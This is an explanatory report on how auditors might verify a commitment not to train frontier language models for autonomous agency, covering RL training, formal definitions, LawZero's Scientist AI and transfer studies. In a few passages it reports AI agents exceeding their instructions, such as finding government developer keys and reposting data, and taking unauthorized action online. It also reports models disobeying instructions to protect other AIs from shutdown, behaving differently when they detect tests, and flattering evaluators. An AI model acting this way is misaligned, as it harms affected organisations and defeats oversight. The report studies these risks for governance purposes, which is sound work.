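# Verifying that a frontier AI model was not trained for autonomous agency

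## The commitment and how models are trained

A large language model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now train them to do more than answer questions. Given tools and a goal, such a model can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. This is called autonomous agency. A developer could instead train a model to reason well about mathematics or chemistry, and make a no-agency-training commitment, which is a promise that it did not train the model to pursue tasks autonomously over many steps.

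Suppose a developer makes the promise and an auditor has to check whether it is true. The auditor can run the finished model and, if the developer agrees, read records and question staff. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, with no record of how they were produced. If the model repairs software unaided, the developer may have trained it to do so, or it may have gained the skill from training meant for something else. The evidence that could confirm the promise therefore depends on how developers train models, and a model can acquire agency at several points in training.

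### Where agency can enter

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a huge, fixed body of text, such as pages scraped from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as behaviour cloning, since the model learns to continue a text as its writers did. Pretraining doesn't aim to teach the model to act, but the web holds terminal logs, debugging threads and now transcripts of AI agents at work, and a model that predicts such text well has presumably learned something about how one step follows another.

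Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response for it to imitate. The model gets better at answering if these responses are answers, and it learns to act if they are records of an agent working (a command, its output, the next command).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from examples. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One attempt, from prompt to score, is an episode. The task, the tools and the scoring program form the RL environment. Developers use RL both for reasoning training, which rewards correct final answers after long written reasoning, and for agentic training, in which the model acts, receives observations and acts again. Developers can also do agentic training without RL, by training the model to imitate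 transcripts.

### Two episodes

A model might be asked how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. It writes out its reasoning, perhaps for several pages. It counts 199 multiples of 5 and 142 multiples of 7, then corrects for having counted the 28 multiples of 35 twice, and ends with 686. A program compares that number with the stored answer and returns a 1. Nothing outside the model responds to it between the prompt and the score. In the formal terms that Zhang and colleagues use for conventional RL on language models, the episode has a horizon of one, meaning that it consists of a single prompt and a single response.

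An episode in software engineering is quite different. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives a full recipe for training on such episodes. Each task starts with a bug report from the code-hosting site GitHub and a snapshot of the project's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model might first search for the function named in the report, and the sandbox returns the results. The model then opens a file, changes a few lines, runs the code, reads the error message and edits again. The episode can last dozens of steps, and each new command depends on the whole history of commands and outputs. It ends when the model issues the submit command, and a test suite then runs on the changed code. The attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, less a deduction if it ran past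 a set number of steps.

To turn scores into learning, Golubev and colleagues had the model attempt each problem ten times and compared the attempts with one another. If R is the score of one attempt, R̄ the average of the ten and σ their standard deviation, the attempt's "advantage" is

A = (R − R̄) / (σ + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. Say three attempts of ten pass. Leaving the step deduction aside, the average is 0.3 and σ is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely, with the same weight for the opening search as for the final edit. When all ten attempts score alike there is nothing to learn, and the researchers drop the problem from that round.

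The formula is the same whether an attempt was one long answer or fifty commands, and researchers have used the same method to train models on mathematics. An auditor who saw only the learning algorithm could hardly tell reasoning training from agentic training, apart from small traces such as the deduction, which the usual version of the method counts in tokens and Golubev and colleagues counted in steps. The environment shows the difference more clearly, particularly whether it responds to the model before the attempt is scored.

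The results also show that a model can gain agency in stages. The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, when given one attempt at each. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. Golubev and colleagues ran it ten times on each of their training tasks, kept the 6,548 transcripts in which the repair passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on them in a single pass. This raised the score to about 20%, and RL on the same kind of task then raised it to 39%. A developer that had promised only to avoid agentic RL could have done the fine-tuning that raised the score from 11% to 20% without breaking its promise.

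### Why make the promise, and why doubt it

Supporters of such a commitment hope to get scientific help from AI with less risk of uncontrolled action. Explaining data, proposing hypotheses and checking proofs do not obviously require a model that can run commands for hours on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, links unchecked agency to dangers ranging from misuse to irreversible loss of human control, and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. LawZero, the non-profit whose research Bengio directs, expects that non-agentic systems could speed up discovery and help oversee agents. Bengio's design is stricter than the commitment. He told 80,000 Hours that it rests on a predictor built without RL, whereas a developer under the commitment could still use RL to teach reasoning.

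In 2026, OpenAI agents gathering information on federal websites went beyond their instructions, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. No non-public information seems to have leaked, but OpenAI warned the agencies and stopped training its latest models until it had more safeguards.

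The first reason to doubt such a commitment is commercial. Golubev and colleagues expect substantial economic impact from agents that debug, write and maintain software, and a developer that withholds agentic training gives up part of that market to rivals that don't. Similar pressure has already led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development if capability far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". A single company's commitment not to train for agency would face the same argument, perhaps more strongly, because it would rule out a whole kind of product.

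The line between training for reasoning and training for agency may also not hold up technically. Golubev and colleagues point out that one can describe even a mathematics answer as a multi-step process, with each token a step, though the process is degenerate because the environment gives no feedback. Habits that help in a long proof, such as breaking up a problem, noticing errors and backtracking, look useful for an agent too. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts from the question of whether models trained only with single-turn RL can reason over several turns, which researchers would not need to ask if the boundary were clear. If much of the skill transfers, a developer could keep the commitment to the letter and still end up with a capable agent.

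### What developers have promised so far

The leading developers openly train models for agency, and their pauses in 2026 are evidence of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had temporarily halted some RL after agents in testing environments took unauthorized action on the internet. Neither company presented its halt as the end of agentic training.

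The companies' longer-term promises and proposals would still allow them to train agents. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. It also adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model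 predicts text, as the main yardstick. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. Its four voluntary commitments are internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports (Center for AI Safety, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

A commitment not to train a model for autonomous agency is still only a proposal. No frontier developer appears to have made one publicly, and there is no audit of one to learn from. Evidence on whether such an audit could work has to come from related cases: published training recipes, developers' admissions of mistakes in their own training, research on verifying limits on computing power, and arms control.

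### What a declaration can leave out

"We did not train this model for agency" is a claim about the model's history, whereas "This model cannot run a software project unaided" is about its abilities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve 11% of the benchmark problems before Golubev and colleagues gave it any agentic training, or 31% if one success in ten attempts counts. Those scores don't show whether its original maker had trained it on similar tasks. A poor score wouldn't show that a developer had not trained for agency either, since the model still failed about four times in five after fine-tuning on thousands of agent transcripts.

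The commitment is about how the model was trained, while the public worries mostly about what the model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn more generally that confirming a developer obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves the policy's purpose.

An auditor needs records to check how a model was trained, and most of those records come from the developer. One such record could be an environment inventory, which is meant to list every RL environment used for the model, with its tools, episode lengths, scoring rule and share of training. The inventory is correct if every entry is true, and complete if nothing relevant is missing. Forty accurate entries for mathematics environments would badly mislead the auditor if the developer had left out a forty-first environment that contained a command line and a code repository.

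Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of this distinction from Iraq. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the declarations. For about two decades the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Then in 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, much of it in places its routine inspections did not reach. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations (US Department of Energy, 2021).

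Completeness has remained harder to verify. In 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more locations. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Even the broader conclusion is worded cautiously. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2022* (2023) reports that inspectors "found no indication" of diversion or undeclared production, which describes the result of a search. Hans Blix, who led the agency when it found the Iraqi programme, conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared activities.

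The comparison has a history in AI policy. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for something like an IAEA for the most capable AI efforts, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules in the same way, into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

A model's auditor has a harder job than a nuclear inspector in one respect, because training data is far easier to hide than plutonium production. Plutonium production leaves waste, and when North Korea's declarations proved inconsistent in 1993, the IAEA asked to take samples at two undeclared sites. The 6,548 transcripts that nearly doubled Qwen's score would fit on a memory stick, since they would come to less than two gigabytes of text even if each had filled the model's 65,000-token window. Even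 with physical material to measure, the IAEA found that it could not effectively check whether a state had declared everything without a high level of co-operation from that state.

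## What counts as training for autonomous agency

People can interpret a commitment not to train a model for autonomous agency as any of three claims. The history claim is that the developer never trained the model on agentic episodes. The capability claim is that the model cannot carry out long tasks by itself. The disposition claim is that the model does not pursue goals of its own. The literal wording of the commitment covers only the history claim.

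### History, capability and disposition

A model's training history does not always match its capability as an agent. A model may pick up an agent's skills from pretraining text alone, and the model that Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned on agent transcripts still failed to fix most bugs.

The disposition claim can be false even when the other two are true. A chatbot trained only on single answers, with rewards for the ones people liked, has never acted in an environment and may be very bad at long tasks. Yet Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that rewarding answers for their effect on evaluators favours answers that steer people, and they give flattery as a present-day example. Bengio traces some hidden goals to an earlier stage, pretraining. He told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect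 other AIs from shutdown. The models gain nothing obvious from this, so he suspects that they are imitating people. In contrast, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes single-turn models as having no persistent goals. If Bengio is right, a history without agentic training would not rule out hidden goals. An agentic history does not prove that a model has goals of its own either, since a model that practised filling in web forms for thousands of episodes may have learned only to fill in forms.

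To verify a claim about how a model was trained, an auditor needs training records that are correct and complete. A claim about what the model can do requires the auditor to test the finished model and make a serious effort at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most the model can do.

Disposition is the hardest of the three to check. Bengio and colleagues suggest a statistical sign of intention, where a system reliably brings about an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. An auditor would have to observe the model in a great many situations to detect this pattern. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good conduct during an audit may reveal little about a model's disposition.

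### One step or many

Zhang and colleagues give a formal version of the line between ordinary RL on language models and agentic RL. In both, the model is a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each output it might produce. Ordinary RL starts from a single state s₀, the prompt. The model produces one response a, the episode ends, and the response receives a score r(a). Training tries to raise

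J = E[ r(a) ]

where E is the average over the responses that π might produce. The score can come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer, so reasoning training fits this description.

In agentic RL the world has a state sₜ at each step t, and the model sees only part of it, the observation oₜ. The model chooses an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Any step may bring a reward R(sₜ, aₜ). Training tries to raise

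J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to t = T − 1

where E is now the average over whole episodes. T is the number of steps, which is more than one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 on the fiftieth step counts for about 0.61. The technical name for this set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process.

When a model repairs a bug, the state is everything in the sandbox, and the observation might be the dozen lines that a search command returns. Because the model sees so little at a time, it has to remember what it has already seen and done. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines each action as depending on the whole history of observations and earlier actions. In one-step training, a model answers once and receives nothing back before it is scored.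 In many-step training, its actions affect what it sees next, and it learns from the outcome of the whole sequence.

Long reasoning doesn't make an episode agentic. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it writes an action. Only the action goes to the environment, so reasoning of any length can belong to a single step. Step-by-step rewards are not a reliable sign of agentic training either. Zhang and colleagues list them as typical of agentic RL, but *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes training over many turns with one score between 0 and 1 at the end, which an auditor who searched only for step-by-step rewards would miss.

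The formal criterion is precise, but two steps are enough to meet it, so an episode with one search and one answer counts just as a week of unsupervised programming does. Concerns about autonomy are a matter of degree, and depend on how many steps the model takes, how much of the world responds to it, and how distant the rewarded outcome is. The number of steps also depends partly on how actions are grouped. Zhang and colleagues allow an action to consist of a sequence of smaller actions, so a script of fifty commands could count as one step.

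### Six borderline cases

A regulator could write the commitment as a rule about steps, tools or purpose. A steps rule would forbid RL episodes in which something outside the model responds before the episode ends. A tools rule would forbid RL episodes in which the model can call outside software. A purpose rule would forbid any training meant to make the model a better agent. The three rules give different results on six kinds of training that a developer might use.

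| Training | Steps rule | Tools rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a code interpreter | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it if the aim is better mathematics |
| One web search, then an answer | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it if the aim is accuracy |
| Long dialogue with a simulated user | Catches it | Misses it | Depends on the aim |
| A software patch in one answer | Misses it | Misses it | Depends on the aim |
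| Agent transcripts in pretraining text | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the developer added them for this |
| Imitation of another model's agent transcripts | Misses it unless extended to transcripts | Misses it unless extended to transcripts | Catches it |

A model being trained on mathematics problems with a code interpreter writes a few lines of Python, reads the output and continues. Zhang and colleagues count a call that only fetches information as an action, so this is agentic training by their definition, even if the developer only wanted reliable arithmetic. An inspector could apply the steps rule or the tools rule by reading the environment's code, which has to contain the interpreter and the loop that returns its output. Deciding whether a rule should forbid such training is harder. A sealed interpreter is a narrow tool, but a model that learns to act and read the result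 may do the same with other tools.

With web search, the number of steps in an episode can depend on a small engineering choice. The episode has two steps if the model writes the query, but only one if the developer's software runs the search beforehand and pastes the results into the prompt, even though the model may read exactly the same pages. An inspector would see from the code which of these happened, and whether anything stops the model after one query.

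In the dialogue case, a second model plays a customer or a pupil, and the model being trained receives its score at the end of the conversation. The tools rule misses this case unless it counts the second model as a tool. The formal definitions also fit poorly. Zhang and colleagues describe text output as leaving the environment unchanged, yet they include user messages among the signals an agent gathers, and text that changes a simulated customer's mind has surely changed the environment. The steps rule is easier to apply because an inspector only has to look for replies that arrive in the middle of an episode. Exempting this case for lack of tools would be a mistake, since the model is learning to get results by influencing someone.

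A model can also learn to repair software without interacting with anything. It receives the bug report and the relevant files and writes a finished patch, and the tests run only afterwards. Both the steps rule and the tools rule allow this kind of training. The developer may just want a model that programs better, or may want a good starting point for an agent. The coding model Kimi-Dev is a test of how well the training works for the second purpose. To apply the purpose rule, an inspector would have to read planning documents and ask staff what they intended, and two honest employees might give different answers.

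A ban on agent transcripts in pretraining data would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to search an enormous body of text and decide, for instance, whether a forum post with pasted terminal output counts. Checking how the transcripts got there is more practical. Some arrive with a general scrape of the web, while others come from a collection that the developer bought and repeated ten times during training. The list of data sources, with the weight given to each, would show the difference without anyone guessing at motives.

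A developer can train one model to imitate another that is already an agent. The student never acts during this training, so a rule that covers only RL episodes misses it. Extending the rule to transcripts of the agent's work would cover this case. An inspector who has the files can recognise these transcripts fairly easily, since special markers usually separate the tool calls from the rest of the text. The training is harder to detect if the student is trained only on the agent's final answers, because no file then contains more than one step. It is unclear how much agency the student would absorb this way.

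### Scientist AI

The most developed design for a non-agentic system is LawZero's Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero wants to maximize intelligence while restricting affordances and goal-directedness.

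A commitment not to train a model for autonomous agency doesn't remove any of these pillars. It means the model isn't trained to use affordances, but a customer can still connect the model to the internet afterwards.

The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Almost everything people have written would enter the training data as a record that somebody said it, and only measurements, program outputs and proofs would enter as facts. A thousand web pages claiming that the Earth is flat would then teach the Predictor about the people who write such pages. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data.

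The design excludes RL through a condition that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Under this condition, nothing in the process may reward, rank or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rules out both training on human approval and choosing among saved versions of the model by how well they did after release. The condition is stricter than a ban on many-step episodes, because such a ban would still let a developer train for approval one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues would also start from random weights instead of an existing language model, since the Predictor may learn only from data in the special format.

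A scaffold, which is software that calls the model and acts on its outputs, would take any actions, such as searching a database. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the chance of success at 55%, but if it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, the scaffold withholds the figure.

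The safety case of July 2026 deals with the possibility that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident, one that underestimates harm so consistently that harmful answers get past this check. Bengio and colleagues prove that at every stage of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When Predictors with random starting weights are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

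Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is checking a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Predictors with a single blind spot that caused all the errors would be far more common. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards harm.

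The proof is a few lines of algebra, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. R and C must both be small, training must be consequence-invariant, and the starting assumptions and data must be neutral. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Adversarial testing could show that R is too large, but could not certify that it is small. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting raw text into the special format, but no finished algorithm. The case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

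Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence invariance is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", though they think a developer could design a training objective that has the property by construction. An auditor would then need to read the objective, the code that updates the weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. The best evidence would therefore be in the training records, even for a system designed to exclude agency.

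### The chess objection

Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and they use an ordinary classifier as their example of a system with no goals. But suppose a developer trains a classifier to grade chess moves, using a fixed library of annotated games. Someone then adds a few lines of code that run the classifier on every legal move and play the one with the highest grade. The classifier is now a chess player, and a good one if its grades are accurate. Its weights haven't changed, and the only difference is that the grades are now used to choose moves. Critics conclude that the line between predictor and agent is much less sharp than LawZero suggests, since any language-model agent could also be described as merely predicting the next token.

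In LawZero's best reply, Bengio and colleagues first acknowledge that a system can be agentic even if the Predictor inside it is not. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that you can get a policy from the Predictor by asking how likely each action is to achieve a goal, and that he intends to build agents this way.

The remaining part of LawZero's position is about where the goal is. In the chess program, the goal is a line of code that anyone can read. If a programmer changes that line to pick the lowest-graded move, the program will lose as readily as it used to win, with the same classifier. The classifier's training never rewarded victories, so it gave the classifier no incentive to skew its grades to protect a win. It is harder to be confident of this with a model trained by rewarding results.

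This is a good answer on disposition, but it doesn't support the capability claim, because the classifier with its extra lines of code can beat an opponent as a chess engine can. The July safety case also doesn't cover agents built this way. Bengio thinks similar guarantees would hold if one network both chose the actions and judged their harm, with training that kept the choices from exploiting errors in the judgements, but that argument hasn't been fully worked out. The chess example shows that an auditor checking the commitment can't rely on what a developer calls a model's outputs and has to ask what the model was trained on.

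### A working definition

Of the three rules, the steps rule is the easiest to inspect against, provided it also covers transcripts and earlier versions of the model. It could read as follows:

A developer has trained a model for autonomous agency if it has updated the weights of the model or any of its ancestors on interactive episodes or transcripts of them. An episode is interactive if the model produces an output, receives something from outside that depends on that output, and then produces more output before the episode ends.

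A second copy of the model counts as outside the model. The definition mentions descent because a developer could otherwise take a model that was already an agent, train it further on mathematics alone, and promise that the resulting model was not trained for autonomous agency.

The definition needs two exceptions to be workable. The first is for imitation of conversations that involve no tools. Without it, ordinary chat data would count as training for autonomous agency, because a user's second message usually depends on the assistant's first reply. The second is for transcripts collected in a general web scrape, as long as the developer has not singled them out or given them extra weight. RL in which the model adds one reply to a fixed conversation needs no exception, because it is not interactive.

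Under this definition, training a model to do mathematics with an interpreter, search the web or talk with a simulated user all counts as training for agency. That is stricter than many developers would like. A regulator could permit some of it through named exemptions in the environment inventory, such as one for an interpreter with no network access and a call limit enforced in code. An inspector can check such a limit, whereas a general exemption for "reasoning tools" would bring back the dispute over what the training is for.

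The definition excludes training a model to write software patches in a single answer or to imitate an agent's final answers. It also excludes training in which the model practises on a computer terminal it imagines in its chain of thought, since nothing outside the model responds. The definition does not cover what customers do after release, such as adding a scaffold or fine-tuning the model. It also does not limit what the model can do or what goals it may have. A developer could reward a chatbot for pleasing people, one answer at a time, and still keep a promise not to train for autonomous agency, although LawZero regards this kind of training as a source of hidden goals.

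## How far reasoning training produces agency by itself

An honest developer could still end up with a capable agent if training on mathematics, science questions and single-answer software patches also teaches a model to act. How likely this is depends on transfer, the extent to which a model that gets better at one kind of task also gets better at others.

### The argument from generalization

The argument that reasoning training produces agency has three premises. The first is that reasoning training teaches general habits, such as breaking problems into parts and backtracking. The second is that long tasks mostly require those habits. The third is that a model can use them while acting, even if it has only practised them while writing a single long answer.

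Any of the premises could be false. A model might get better only at algebra. Long tasks might require skills that training on mathematics doesn't teach, such as remembering the output of a command from forty steps earlier or judging when the job is finished. Or the model might reason well but never try to run a command.

A weaker version of the argument is that reasoning training may not be enough to make a model act as an agent, but the model then needs very little agentic training to become a good one. If so, an auditor who confirmed that a model had no agentic training could infer something about it at release, but not after a customer had fine-tuned it for a few hours.

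A good test would start from a base model, which has only been pretrained, with no agent transcripts in its training data. Researchers would train one copy to reason, leave another unchanged, and test both on the same long tasks with the same tools. They would then fine-tune both copies on the same few agent transcripts and repeat the tests. The first round would test the full argument, and the second would test the weaker version. No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions.

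### Transfer to other subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, measured how far gains from RL extend beyond the subjects used in training. They compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on subjects in a model's RL data, but fell by an average of 3.19 points on other subjects.

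Individual models varied widely. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects.

Because the 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model with RL, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming, or knowledge-heavy questions. Training on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa. Neither helped reliably with law, finance or medicine, where the model has to weigh vague or conflicting information instead of following fixed logical steps.

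If agentic tasks follow the same pattern, reasoning training should help an agent that repairs software more than one that handles insurance claims. That is a guess, because the benchmarks consisted of questions and programming problems, not long tasks in which a model acts. The small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and seven of the 18 models started from it or a larger one of the same kind. For these seven, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of additional reasoning training, which is probably smaller than that of the first round.

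In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains to other areas. Most of the models that succeeded had been trained with RL. Models fine-tuned on written solutions often got worse at ordinary tasks such as following instructions.

They then ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was correct. Neither copy received any outside input while writing an answer, so both kinds of training count as reasoning training under the working definition. The scores below are percentages.

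| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

ACPBench is the closest of these to agency because its questions are about actions and their consequences. Both kinds of training raised the score greatly, but the model only answers questions about plans and never carries one out. The low starting score also suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the expected form. A base model has had little practice at answering questions, so almost any training in doing so would help.

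This low starting score has a large effect on the measure that Huan and colleagues use for transfer. Their Transferability Index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other reasoning tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

where the relative gain on a benchmark is the improvement divided by the starting score. Going from 10.7 to 65.4 on ACPBench is a relative gain of 511%, while going from 29.7 to 40.6 on LiveCodeBench is a gain of 37%. Huan and colleagues report an index of about 80 for the copy trained with RL. Recalculating it from their published scores gives about 84, and leaving out ACPBench reduces that to about 15. Most of the measured transfer therefore comes from one benchmark, and on that benchmark RL did slightly worse than imitation.

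The more useful finding for an auditor may be how little RL changed the model. On one word problem, Huan and colleagues found that the copy trained by RL departed from the original model's preferred choice at 15 tokens, while the copy trained by imitation did so at 390. In the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they now attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, rather than to RL itself. A model that changes so little presumably keeps whatever it learned about acting from pretraining. If it later performs well as an agent, the mathematics training may have preserved that skill rather than created it.

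### From answering to acting

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* compares reasoning with and without actions more directly. The researchers took questions from standard sets, including the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K, and put each one inside a web page. The model had to read the page, click on a box, type its answer and submit it. On GSM8K, a model that did well with plain-text questions did very badly on the web page. It tended to describe what it was about to click and skip the mathematics. The researchers also ran a version with the question copied into the prompt, to check whether the model was misreading the page.

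They then used RL to train the model on a few thousand MATH questions in the web-page format, rewarding it only for submitting a correct answer. After about one pass through the questions, the performance gap between the text and web-page formats had shrunk drastically. The model also improved on web-page versions of MMLU, a test covering subjects such as history, law and biology.

The training that worked was interactive. The model clicked, saw the page change and acted again, so the working definition counts it as agentic training, and the post doesn't show that mathematics training produces agents by itself. The reasoning that the model had learned from text alone did not carry over. The post is undated, names no model and gives no figures, and a better prompt or scaffold might have closed some of the gap without any training. Still, it is evidence against the premise that a model can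 use its reasoning habits as soon as it has to act.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, found a similar pattern with a code interpreter. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, letting them run Python code up to five times per problem and later up to ten. They also rewarded correctly formatted tool calls. On three sets of mostly scientific questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.7% without tools and 38.7% with an interpreter it had not been trained to use. Their trained model of the same size averaged 53.2%. The corresponding scores for the 32-billion-parameter models were 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0%.

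Giving these models a tool without any practice in using it made them perform worse. After practising with it on mathematics, they could also use it for physics and biology. This matters to a regulator considering an exemption for sealed interpreters, because the models learn a way of working that is not specific to mathematics. However, they only answered exam-style questions with a handful of tool calls, and were not tested on running a software project.

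Long reasoning may even hinder acting. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* that models already trained to write long chains of thought needed tool-use transcripts before agentic RL worked well on them, and that ordinary instruction-following models were better starting points. Models trained on long reasoning tend to reason through a problem instead of calling a tool. An auditor shouldn't mistake this habit for a lack of ability, since a little imitation training may be enough to change it.

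Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning on records of a model really using tools with fine-tuning on artificial records, made by replacing steps of written reasoning with tool calls. A model with 4 billion parameters answered an average of 33% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly after fine-tuning on the real records, and 4% after fine-tuning on the artificial ones. Yu and colleagues think a model learns from the real records when to call a tool and what to do if the call fails, which the artificial records leave out. If so, this part of agency comes from examples of acting and not from reasoning alone.

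Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, argues that reasoning alone was not enough for agents. The developers gave the same introductory agentic training to a Qwen base model and to a version of their own model that had been through reasoning training but had seen no tool-use data. Their own model did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks. Qwen's pretraining may have included agent data, which would explain part of the gap, and the two models differ in other ways.

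The developers then ran a better-controlled comparison by adding agentic data to their own model's pretraining. The gap with Qwen narrowed substantially, and the new version matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. It also trained more stably in later RL and reached a higher level. Some of the added data was ordinary text about multi-step procedures, rewritten as records of tool use.

Even agentic training doesn't always transfer well to new environments. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports that agents trained with RL in one environment could handle harder tasks there, but performed unpredictably in environments they had not seen. Their performance depended on how much the new environment differed in background knowledge and in the form of its observations and actions. If practice at acting in one environment often fails to help in another, it would be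 surprising if training on mathematics, which involves no acting, helped in all of them.

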